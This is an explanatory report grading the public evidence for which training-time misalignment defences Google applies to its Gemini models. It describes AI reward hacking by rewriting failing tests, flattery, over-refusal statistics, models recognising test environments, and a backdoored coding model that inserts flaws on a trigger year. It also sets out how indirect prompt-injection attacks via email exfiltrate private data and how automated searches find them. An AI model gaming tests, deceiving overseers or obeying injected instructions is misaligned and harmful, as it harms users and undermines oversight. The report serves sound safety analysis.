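# Which Misalignment Training Defences Google Applies to Gemini Models: The Public Evidence

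## What Google proposed in 2025, and what counts as evidence of use

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, develops the Gemini family of AI models, which Google offers to the public and to business customers. These models learn their behaviour from examples and feedback, so their developers can shape what they do but cannot specify all of it in advance. Misalignment occurs when a model acts in ways that it knows, or could tell, its developers did not intend. A training-time defence changes how the model learns to prevent this, whereas filters and monitors are placed around a model after training.

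Google DeepMind published a long list of such defences in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how the company hopes to avoid severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its 30 authors include Shane Legg, the company's co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist. They plan for a system that matches or beats 99 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that AI this capable will exist by 2030. Because it might arrive so soon, they give priority to methods that developers can easily add to their existing process for building models. It is therefore reasonable to look for these methods in the Gemini models Google has released since.

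### Misuse and misalignment

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who or what drives the harm. In misuse, a user deliberately asks the AI system for something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system does something harmful that nobody asked for. *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the blog post that announced the paper (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already hold. The paper leaves aside honest mistakes by an AI system and harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems.

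The definition of misalignment depends heavily on the word "knows", which the paper uses very broadly. It counts a harmful output as misaligned if the output has an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor present in the system or its training process that the system could in principle predict, even if it could not put that factor into words. By contrast, if the system tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the harm is a mistake. Flattery counts as misalignment because the assistant praises an argument after inferring that the user likes it, which its developers would not endorse as a reason.

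The paper traces misalignment to two sources. Specification gaming occurs when the reward or the training data favour behaviour the designers did not want. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a goal that fits its training data but leads to bad behaviour in new situations.

Google's 2025 proposal has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. The second assumes that this has failed and treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access and monitoring its actions. Google considers training more important in the long run because it expects AI systems to help align later ones. An aligned model would try its best at that work, while a misaligned model might sabotage it even if safeguards kept the model from doing severe harm.

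### How a model learns

Training has several stages, and one small request can show what each contributes. Suppose a programmer writes: "This test fails. Please fix the date function."

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, code and other material. A model that has only been pretrained continues the programmer's message with text that resembles its training data. It might produce a corrected function, or a message from a second programmer complaining about the same fault.

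Everything after that is post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, in this case a repaired function with a line of explanation. After SFT, the model answers the request. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as running the test, or from a reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they tend to prefer. RL with a reward model of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

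Suppose one answer repairs the date function and another rewrites the test so that it always passes. If the reward depends only on whether the test passes, both answers earn the full reward, and training reinforces both. Rewriting the test to earn the reward is an example of reward hacking, a form of specification gaming.

### The training-time proposals

The defences that Shah and colleagues propose act at different points in this process:

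- **Amplified oversight** uses AI systems to help a person judge an output as well as that person could with a full grasp of the system's reasons and unlimited time to reflect.
- **Guiding model behaviour** turns the resulting judgements into training, through RL or through richer feedback such as written critiques.
- **Robust training** widens the range of inputs in training so that good behaviour holds in unfamiliar situations.
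- **Active learning**, a technique for robust training, picks out the inputs about which the model is most uncertain or on which its behaviour matters most.
- **Automated adversarial training** searches by machine for inputs that make the model behave badly, then trains it to behave well on them.
- **Online training after deployment** uses what happens in real use to keep improving the model.

Amplified oversight addresses specification gaming. In the date function example, an AI critic could point out to the human judge that one of the two answers had altered the test. Robust training addresses failures that can remain even when the judge is good, because a model may do well on every input its developers thought of and still fail on a rare one they missed.

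The paper also proposes changes to training under the heading "safer design patterns", some of which are expected to reduce performance. One is myopic optimisation, which limits how far ahead training rewards a model for planning. Another is to remove pretraining text that describes AI systems as hard to align, since a model may learn to behave like the systems it reads about. The paper also suggests training models to keep users informed and to cooperate when people correct them.

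### Research plan or current practice

Shah and colleagues call their approach a "research agenda" and "a roadmap rather than a solution". For misuse, however, they say they test models for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards where a test finds them: "This is the approach we put into practice at Google DeepMind". For amplified oversight, they "plan to focus" mainly on debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers before a judge.

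The announcement, by contrast, contains a sentence that taken alone describes current practice, but it is weak evidence that debate or anything like it had shaped a Gemini model. After stating the goal of training AI systems to pursue the right goals, Dragan and colleagues write, "We do this through amplified oversight". They define amplified oversight as being able to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad, and add that this is relatively easy now. Ordinary grading by people fits that description. The post also doesn't connect the sentence to any Gemini model.

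The label "research agenda" also doesn't rule out that Google already uses some of the proposed methods. The paper's account of oversight begins with SFT and RLHF, which developers across the industry were already using, and it allows for an optimistic case in which such methods turn out to be largely sufficient. The gap between what Google proposed and what it does therefore depends partly on which methods count as misalignment defences. Proof that human preferences were used to train Gemini would show only that Google follows standard practice. Evidence of whether it has added anything to that practice has to come mostly from what Google has published about particular models.

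### What Google's documents can show

A technical report is the most likely place to find training described at length, but it usually covers a whole family of models. The Gemini 2.5 report, for example, covers models ranging from the cheap 2.0 Flash-Lite to the most capable 2.5 models. A general statement about such a family doesn't establish that every model was trained the same way.

Model cards are shorter. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, defines them as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. The index reaches Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated 13 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that cards should give essential information on limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance, and that the company may revise them after publication. A card can tie a method to a named model, but often in very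 few words. For the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind described the post-training data in one sentence, as instructions paired with responses, human preference data and tool-use data. Readers can't tell from this whether an AI critic helped with the grading. Some cards also have to be read alongside another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, evaluation approach and safety policies.

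The Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) is Google's set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards. It dates from May 2024 and reached version 3.1 in April 2026. In an FSF report, Google applies the rules to one model. In the report on Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, Google DeepMind looks for scenarios in which the model could give "threat actors meaningful uplift" towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Such a report is good evidence of what a model can do, but Google has less reason to explain in it how training formed the model's goals.

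Google DeepMind uses "safety report" more loosely, for the documents that contain full evaluation results and mitigation plans, which the model cards summarise. These reports can name both a safeguard and the model that received it.

Research papers and posts give the most detail on how a method works and what happened when someone tried it. But the researchers may have tested it on a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, that no customer uses. A good result shows that the method can work on Gemini, but does not show whether the teams behind the released models adopted it.

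A model can also be in wide use before the document that would describe its training exists. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, although Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. When the card appeared, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that a more complete safety report would come "once per model family".

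### Four grades of evidence

Claims about Gemini's training fall into four grades, according to how closely the published evidence ties a method to a released model. The invented claim "Google trains Gemini to report its own mistakes" illustrates the difference.

| Grade | What Google would have published | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stated for a named model | A model card with the sentence "In reinforcement learning, we rewarded this model for reporting its own mistakes" | Google says that the method shaped this model |
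| Stated for Gemini in general | A web page with the sentence "We train Gemini to report its own mistakes", without a version | Google says that it uses the method somewhere in the family |
| Tested on Gemini in research | A paper whose authors trained a copy of a Gemini model this way and measured the effect | The method is feasible on Gemini; its use in a released model is unknown |
| Not disclosed | Nothing on the subject | Neither use nor non-use |

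The grades measure disclosure, not effectiveness, so a method that Google states for a named model might do very little. Even the top grade relies on Google's word, and it does not show whether the method took up a tenth of the training or a thousandth. A statement about one model also does not automatically cover related models. In a related post on X, reported by Fortune, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology and a critic of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, warned that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from their base model.

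### Two rules of reading

Google may use a method without disclosing it. When researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked how Google acquires its training data, the company replied that it uses most of the industry methods on their list and then described the data in broad terms. The center's *Google Transparency Report* scored this answer zero and marked it "Not disclosed", although Google had certainly acquired data by some method. The lowest of the four grades likewise records only a gap in what Google has published.

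How much an omission counts as evidence depends on what the document covers. An FSF report on biological weapons would not mention debate even if Google used it. If a technical report listed the safety training methods and left out debate, that would be some reason to doubt that debate played a large part, though a company may also leave out a useful technique to keep it from rivals. Evidence is also harder to collect for some defences than for others. Shah and colleagues concede that myopic optimisation helps most in settings where nobody would notice the problem it prevents, which makes its value hard to demonstrate.

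The other rule is that a method counts according to its purpose, so training against harmful requests is not automatically a defence against misalignment. Shah and colleagues place refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down such requests, in their chapter on misuse. They discuss adversarial training in that chapter too, as a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that users craft to get round a refusal), and again in the chapter on misalignment, where the search is for situations in which the model goes wrong of its own accord. Classifying a use of adversarial training therefore requires knowing which inputs the developers searched for and which behaviour they penalised.

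Google describes automated red teaming, in which an internal team constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses, as protection against misuse. It credits the technique with better resistance to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) links the company's security work to Gemini 2.5 by name. This is specific evidence of a defence against outside attackers, but it does not show whether the same model would rewrite a failing test when no attacker is present.

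A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Shah and colleagues recount, showed that a model can go through standard safety training and keep a harmful behaviour that the training never revealed. The researchers trained coding models to insert security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then applied standard RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The models still inserted the flaws whenever the prompt gave that year. Hubinger's team had planted the fault on purpose, so the result does not establish how often such a fault would arise or persist in ordinary training.

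## The safety training described for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3

The fullest public account of Gemini's safety training is in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a June 2025 technical report on four models: 2.0 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. It is little more than a page long and begins with two sets of written criteria. Google's content policies rule out six kinds of output: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. Under its "desiderata", Gemini should fulfil the user's request unless every way of doing so would break a policy, and should refuse respectfully, without assuming bad intent.

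Google turns these criteria into automated tests, which guide development from one model version to the next. It then trains models towards the criteria in pretraining, SFT and RL.

### Pretraining

Google removes material that breaks its strictest policies from the pretraining data. Shah and colleagues proposed a different filter, which would remove text that describes AI systems as hard to align. Google does not mention using such a filter for Gemini 2.5.

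It also names "conditional pre-training" as a safety method but doesn't define it. In AI research the term usually means labelling the training text, for example as acceptable or harmful, so that developers can later ask the model for the acceptable kind. Google may mean the same, because it mentioned "tagging" of pretraining data when Stanford CRFM asked about the purpose of each training stage. The technical report does describe a test, new with Gemini 2.0, of how well developers can steer a model towards different viewpoints and values. Google says this helps with alignment in post-training, though the test itself only measures the model.

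### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, Google looks for prompts on which Gemini behaves badly. Some come from people's conversations with the model, and others from AI models and tools that probe it for weaknesses. A response needs improvement if it breaks a policy, or if the model refuses when it could have given a helpful answer within the policies.

Google then revises the response and trains the model on the better version. People do part of the revision, and the rest is automated, using recipes "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI", an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Google publishes neither the recipes nor any principles behind them. During the process, Google runs automated tests of safety and other qualities to catch fixes that make the model worse in other ways.

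### Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback

In the RL stage, the reward for safety and helpfulness combines two scores. One comes from a Data Reward Model, a standard reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses. The other comes from a critic, a language model that Google prompts to grade responses against a written rubric. Google calls the combination "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback", or RL*F.

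The critic is much easier to change than the reward model. Google can rewrite the critic's rubric without collecting any data, but it has to collect new human comparisons to correct a fault in the reward model.

Google publishes no rubric, scores or formula for combining the scores, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a user asks, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" Under the critic's rubric, any answer that breaks a policy scores zero. Other answers get 4 points for staying within the policies, up to 4 for answering the question and up to 2 for a respectful tone. The final reward is the average of the two scores.

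| Gemini's answer | Reward model | Critic | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the dangerous combinations and explains the risk | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Refuses and accuses the user of wanting to make poison gas | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Lists the combinations and explains how to produce the most gas | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Training would make the model more likely to give the helpful answer and less likely to give either of the others. The unjustified refusal scores almost as low as the dangerous answer, even though it breaks no policy.

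The same training could discourage reward hacking. In the earlier example of the failing date function, a rubric could deduct points from any answer that altered the test. Google doesn't say whether any of its rubrics do this. The reward model might encourage some misalignment, because it learns what people prefer, and people may prefer flattery.

Safety training is only part of Gemini's RL. Google says that it used more computing power for RL in Gemini 2.5 than in Gemini 1.5, and that it focused on "verifiable rewards", which are based on results a program can check, and "model-based generative rewards", which are apparently judgements by another model. It also trained Gemini 2.5 on multi-step tasks and tool use, where a model can earn reward by rewriting a test. Google doesn't explain whether the safety critic also grades these tasks, so the critic's existence is weak evidence of protection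 against reward hacking in code.

### Which behaviours the training targets

Google tracks policy violations, unjustified refusals, tone and instruction following. All four concern the quality of a chatbot's answers more than misalignment, but some overlap with it.

Most policy violations are misuse, because they arise when a user asks for something harmful. A model that harassed a user who had asked an innocent question would be misaligned, but Google's figures don't separate the two cases. Reducing unjustified refusals makes a model more useful but does little to control what it does when it complies.

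Tone is slightly connected to misalignment, because an objective tone leaves less room for flattery. However, the later model cards mostly define the tone metric as how objective the model's tone is when it refuses.

Instruction following comes closest to a defence against misalignment. A model that ignores its instructions to pursue another aim is misaligned, so training it to follow them should help. But Google combines instruction following with helpfulness in a single metric and says its work on this metric was specifically meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests. Following instructions also doesn't rule out misaligned behaviour, since a model told to "make this test pass" could literally comply by rewriting the test.

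Google told Stanford CRFM that it uses SFT and RL*F "to align the model to the policies and desiderata" and to enable other capabilities. Alignment here means following the content rules and being helpful. Neither the policies nor the desiderata require the model to admit its mistakes, stay within the limits of a task or accept correction. Training on them may also make a model more likely to do these things, but Google reports no test of that.

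### The safety results for Gemini 2.5

Google compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro, and the three smaller models with 1.5 Flash. A minus sign for policy violations means fewer violations, and a plus sign for tone or helpfulness means an improvement.

| Model | Violations, English text | Violations, text in other languages | Violations, answers about images | Tone | Helpfulness and instruction following |
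|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash-Lite | −14.3% | −7.3% | +4.6% | +8.4% | −19.7% |
| 2.0 Flash | −12.7% | −7.8% | +5.2% | +1.5% | −13.2% |
| 2.5 Flash | −8.2% | +1.1% | +6.4% | +7.9% | +13.6% |
| 2.5 Pro | −0.9% | −3.5% | +1.8% | +18.4% | +14.8% |

Google gives no starting rates and doesn't state whether the changes it reports are relative or in percentage points. If the starting rate were 10 per cent, for instance, a relative fall of 14.3 per cent would leave 8.6 per cent, but a fall of 14.3 percentage points would be impossible.

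The 2.0 models broke the text policies less often than their predecessor but were much less helpful. Google acknowledges that they refused a wide variety of harmless requests and says it trained the 2.5 models to refuse fewer. The 2.5 models were much more helpful than the 1.5 models, but 2.5 Flash lost some of 2.0 Flash's improvement in text safety. Google adds that a greater willingness to engage can affect its automated safety scores. Its staff reviewed the flagged responses and judged nearly all to be false alarms or minor violations, mostly in creative writing where a user had explicitly asked for sexually suggestive or hateful content.

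These numbers come from the tests that Google uses during development, so some improvement is to be expected. Google's "assurance evaluations" are a more demanding check, which a separate group runs on prompts that the developers don't see. Google reports only that the 2.5 models had lower violation rates on these evaluations than the 1.5 and 2.0 families in most modalities (types of input such as text or images). The rates tended to be slightly higher when the evaluation included the model's visible reasoning.

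Neither set of results isolates the effect of safety training, because Google also changed the architecture, the data and the rest of the training between generations. Stanford CRFM gave Google no point for disclosing the effect of its safety measures because the company had compared different models rather than the same model with and without the measures.

### What the Gemini 3 cards add

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, published in November 2025, names the model's safety measures without describing them. It lists dataset filtering, conditional pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, "safety policies and desiderata", and product-level measures such as safety filtering. Only the first four are training methods, since the policies are criteria and the product-level measures are applied around the finished model. The card links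 critic feedback to a specific model, but it doesn't describe the critic or its rubric.

Google gave Stanford the same six items, in the same words, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the list can't show whether safety training changed between the two generations. Google did change its description of the training data. For Gemini 2.5, it listed instruction data, human preference data and tool-use data. For Gemini 3 Pro, the description omits tool-use data and adds capability-related RL data, including data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

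The word "misalignment" appears in the Gemini 3 Pro card only as the name of an exploratory test area. The model solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness (its grasp of its own circumstances) and 1 of 4 on stealth. Such scores measure whether a model could evade its overseers and are weak evidence of whether training made it less inclined to try. The card lists two main risks, jailbreaks and a possible decline in quality over long conversations.

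On Google's automated tests, Gemini 3 Pro's violation rate was 10.4 percentage points lower than 2.5 Pro's for text and 3.1 points higher for images. The figure for unjustified refusals rose by 3.7 points. Google doesn't state in this card whether lower is better for refusals, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) states that it is. If the same convention applies, Gemini 3 Pro became more cautious, after Google had worked to make 2.5 Pro less so.

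Google DeepMind names no training method for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026. It says the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card for the training data and safety measures. The five automated safety scores all changed by less than one percentage point. This is consistent with unchanged safety training, but different training could also have produced similar scores.

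Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) also refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for training data and safety measures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* model card (2026) refers to the 3.1 Pro card for safety measures, and that card refers to the 3 Pro card. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gathered what details it could from these links but still listed the model's training data and methods as undisclosed.

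The July 2026 card for Gemini 3.6 Flash contains the one new statement about safety training in the main Flash series: "We also trained the model to minimize refusals for beneficial uses." Google DeepMind also strengthened the safeguards against jailbreaks related to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Neither change addresses misalignment. Despite the new training, unjustified refusals rose by 0.25 points compared with 3.5 Flash, perhaps because the stronger safeguards made the model refuse more often.

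A month later, references to safety training became sparser. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) have no section on risks and mitigations, which earlier cards had used to direct readers to the list that includes critic feedback. The references for training data remain, and following five of them from 3.8 Flash leads to the Gemini 3 Pro card. Its description of the training data includes instruction data, RL data and human preference data but no critic. This doesn't mean that Google stopped using critics, especially since each of these models builds on the one before.

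Google reuses much of the other wording from one model card to the next, sometimes with mistakes. For example, the Gemini 3 Flash card refers at one point to the training data of Gemini 3 Pro Image, and the acceptable-use line in the 3.8 Flash card still names 3.7 Flash. A repeated sentence is therefore weaker evidence about a particular model than one written for that model.

The safety scores, by contrast, are new each time, and some got worse. Violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 points from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, which Google DeepMind describes as a slight regression. Google DeepMind reports that 3.7 Flash can correctly recognise when it is in a testing environment, although it could not get round the test's restrictions. This matters for any safety score because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use.

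### The dispute over disclosure

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite its promise in Seoul, and published the Gemini 2.5 technical report almost three months later, on 17 June 2025. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) notes that Google had made similar commitments at the White House in 2023 and under a G7 code of conduct later that year. A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that documentation was "forthcoming" and that Google had tested the model before releasing it.

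The card that followed in April was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston called it "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He pointed out that it lacked red-teaming results and argued that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to withhold the results until the full release. Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a more detailed technical report with the final version.

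Google kept that promise with the June report, which makes Bankston's second explanation more plausible but doesn't show when Google completed each test. Even a model card published on time might have left out how Google trains against misalignment, because the White House commitment covered reporting on safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, but not on training methods.

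Stanford's transparency index of December 2025 did ask about training. Stanford CRFM gave Google points for naming the stages of Gemini 2.5 Pro's development, the purpose of each stage and the safety measures in post-training. Google got none for several details that would show how the training works in practice:

- the instructions it gives to the people who produce training data;
- the capabilities it specifically optimised in post-training;
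- the division of computing power among its teams;
- the risk that each safety measure is meant to reduce.

Google often justified its refusals to answer by saying that details could help attackers or competitors. That is a plausible reason to withhold computing budgets or data sources, but a less persuasive reason to withhold the link between risks and safety measures, which Google could describe in general terms.

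Google's list of risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control. When Stanford asked which post-training measures address which risks, Google described how it identifies risks but named no measure for deceptive alignment. This missing link between measures and risks is also the most important omission for misalignment. In another answer, Google said it may use automated monitoring against deceptive behaviour once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Monitoring is applied to a model that has already been trained, whereas the measures Google listed against misuse include further safety training.

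### Methods named in each document

The table grades the evidence in the documents on Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. "Named model" and "Gemini in general" are short for the two grades that rest on a statement by Google, and "by reference" means that the statement is in an earlier card. The technical report is graded "Gemini in general" because it describes one process for a whole family, although Google trained the smaller 2.5 models partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's predictions. Google does not present a training method as a defence against misalignment in any of these documents.

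| Document | Data filtering | Conditional pretraining | SFT | Human feedback in RL | Critic feedback in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 technical report | Gemini in general | Gemini in general | Gemini in general | Gemini in general | Gemini in general |
| Google's answers to Stanford CRFM on 2.5 Pro | Named model | Named model | Named model | Named model | Named model |
| Google DeepMind, 3 Pro card | Named model | Named model | Named model | Named model | Named model |
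| Google DeepMind, 3 Flash card | By reference | By reference | By reference | By reference | By reference |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 Pro card | By reference | By reference | By reference | By reference | By reference |
| Google DeepMind, 3.5 Flash card | By reference | By reference | By reference | By reference | By reference |
| Google DeepMind, 3.6 Flash card | By reference | By reference | By reference | By reference | By reference |
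| Google DeepMind, 3.7 Flash card | By reference | Not disclosed | By reference, as instruction data | By reference, as preference data | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind, 3.8 Flash card | By reference | Not disclosed | By reference, as instruction data | By reference, as preference data | Not disclosed |

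## Adversarial training and other robust training

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model behave badly, decide what it should have done in each case, and train it to respond that way. They then repeat the process, because the retrained model may fail on different inputs. In the example of the failing date function, they might look for programming tasks on which the model rewrites the test and pair each one with an honest answer. A second search would show whether the model had learned to leave tests alone or only to avoid the tricks in the first batch.

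Google has described one such loop in detail, which it used to train Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injection. The white paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) explains how Google built the training data and how well the trained model resisted attacks.

### Training Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection

In the white paper's main scenario, Gemini can read and send a user's email. An attacker sends the user a message containing hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, Gemini reads the message and, if the attack works, sends the user's passport number to the attacker. The attack can work because current models don't reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only process.

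An attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working call to the email tool with the attacker's address and the correct private data, so a program can score each attempt. Google therefore automated the search for attacks, using programs that revise a malicious message until it works across many invented conversations. Google then tests the message on conversations not used in the search. In every scenario Google tried, at least one of three search methods produced a message that worked in more than 70 per cent of test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. A highly successful message cost less than $10 to produce.

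Google turned these attacks into training data in three steps:

1. It generated realistic conversations involving many different tools and kinds of private information.
2. It inserted attacks that had worked. The search methods supplied a small number of strong examples, from which a model wrote many thousands more.
3. It produced a correct response to each attack by running Gemini again with an added warning not to reveal private information. A classifier removed any response that still followed the attacker, leaving those that did what the user had asked.

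The training examples pair the conversation and the attack with the safe response Gemini gave when warned, apparently leaving out the warning itself. Gemini thus learns to respond safely without it. Because Gemini wrote the responses, they were close to its usual output, so training on them was less likely to damage its other abilities. Google used the examples for SFT and added adversarial training in RL, which doesn't need example responses.

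### Attack success before and after

Shi and colleagues then ran new attack searches against Gemini 2.5. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best attack obtained a passport number from the Flash version of each model. Two of the search methods, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and Actor-Critic, produce attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random text.

| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
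|---|---|---|---|
| Email, included in training | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, included in training | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, included in training | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, excluded from training | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, excluded from training | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, excluded from training | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47 per cent, but their table shows that they mean percentage points, as the average attack success rate fell from 89 to 42 per cent. The training stopped almost all attacks based on random text but was much less effective against persuasive language. For two of the three methods, the protection also extended to the calendar tool, which Google had left out of the training data.

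Gemini 2.5 looked far safer when the attackers couldn't adapt. Google had first tested it on 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. The test with adaptive attacks is also limited, because Google used the same search methods to create the training data and to run the test, so the protection against other methods is unknown.

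Because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many ways, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but results from earlier versions give some reason to credit it. Shi and colleagues had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that greater capability did not bring similar gains in robustness. Some versions became easier to attack as they got better at following instructions. In its Gemini 2.5 technical report, Google likewise found that TAP succeeded 16.2 percentage points more often against 2.0 Flash than against 1.5 Flash. The trend reversed in Gemini 2.5, when Google added adversarial training.

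In Google's tests, 2.5 Pro resisted attacks less well overall than 2.5 Flash. In the email scenario, Actor-Critic succeeded against Pro 61.4 per cent of the time and Beam Search 63.8 per cent. TAP succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time, less often than against Flash. Google concludes that the larger model's greater capability still limits how well its defences work.

Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of general ability, contrary to a common view that it makes models worse. Their main published evidence is that a preview of 2.5 Flash matched other top models on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between answers, with a score of 1392. This shows that an adversarially trained model can be competitive, but not how it would have scored without the training.

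In the calendar scenario, the hardest case, Google added an external defence, a warning about private information in the prompt, and TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 fell from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. The same warning had held the rate to 10.8 per cent for Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning rather than the training. But a blanket warning is awkward in a real product, since users sometimes want an assistant to share their data with people they trust. Shi and colleagues regard adversarial training as necessary but insufficient, and recommend combining it with safeguards outside the model.

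Google attributes the greater resistance of both 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro to this use of adversarial training. The evidence grade is "stated for a named model".

### Automated red teaming

Google applies a similar search to the content of Gemini's answers. In the automated red teaming described in the Gemini 2.5 technical report, some copies of Gemini act as attackers that try to draw a bad response from the model under test. Other Gemini models, some fine-tuned for the purpose, act as judges, and the attackers use their scores to improve. Google starts the process from its written policies, topics in the news and problems that staff have escalated. The process can produce thousands of useful examples an hour, which Google uses in both tests and training sets.

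In these contests, Gemini 1.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content 43.5 per cent of the time and 2.5 Pro 24.3 per cent. The rate for 2.5 Flash was 26.9 per cent, slightly higher than the 25.2 per cent for 2.0 Flash. The rate of unhelpful responses fell from 8.9 per cent for 1.5 Pro to 6.1 per cent for 2.5 Pro. The attackers were trying to cause these failures, so ordinary users would probably see them less often.

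Google also uses automated red teaming to find answers that are unhelpful, biased or wrong in tone, which can occur even when the user's request is innocent. The same attackers could look for ordinary programming tasks on which Gemini rewrites a test, if the judge penalised cheating. Google doesn't mention cheating or deception among the behaviours it searches for. Its use of automated red teaming to create training data is "stated for Gemini in general", but only for the failures it lists.

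### Prompt-injection scores for Gemini 4

Google has since reported much lower attack success rates on a prompt-injection benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives the rate as 0.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and zero for Gemini 4 Carbon, a later model for software engineering and cybersecurity.

These rates are not comparable with those in the white paper, because Shi and colleagues report how often the best attack against each model worked, whereas a benchmark score is normally an average over many attacks. If one attack in a thousand always worked and the rest always failed, the average would be 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who found the right one would succeed every time. A test that uses a fixed set of attacks, like the one on which Gemini 2.5 scored 18 per cent, can miss much of a model's vulnerability.

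A benchmark score also doesn't isolate the effect of training. Google describes Carbon's safeguards as a combination of model training, real-time defences against misuse, resistance to prompt injection and monitoring of the model's reasoning. It says it ran some evaluations without guardrails, but it says this alongside the scores for finding and fixing software flaws, so it may not apply to prompt injection. Shi and colleagues planned to keep improving the training for later models, but the Gray Swan scores are not evidence that Google did so.

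### Consistency training

In the white paper, Google used Gemini's behaviour after a warning as the target for its behaviour without one. Later in 2025, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a related idea more generally in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They start from the observation that a model often responds well to a plain request but badly when the user adds something irrelevant. In sycophancy, the addition is the user's mistaken opinion, and the model agrees with it. In a jailbreak, the addition is text designed to get round a refusal.

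Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" correctly but changes its answer when the user adds "I think it's 5". Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced earlier, has the model answer the plain question, then uses SFT to train it to give the same answer when the opinion is present. Because the current model generates the training answers afresh, nobody has to write them, and they don't go out of date when developers change their rules or improve the model.

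Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. Training minimises the average, over the model's layers and the matching words at the end of the two prompts, of

‖*h*(prompt with addition) − *h*₀(plain prompt)‖²

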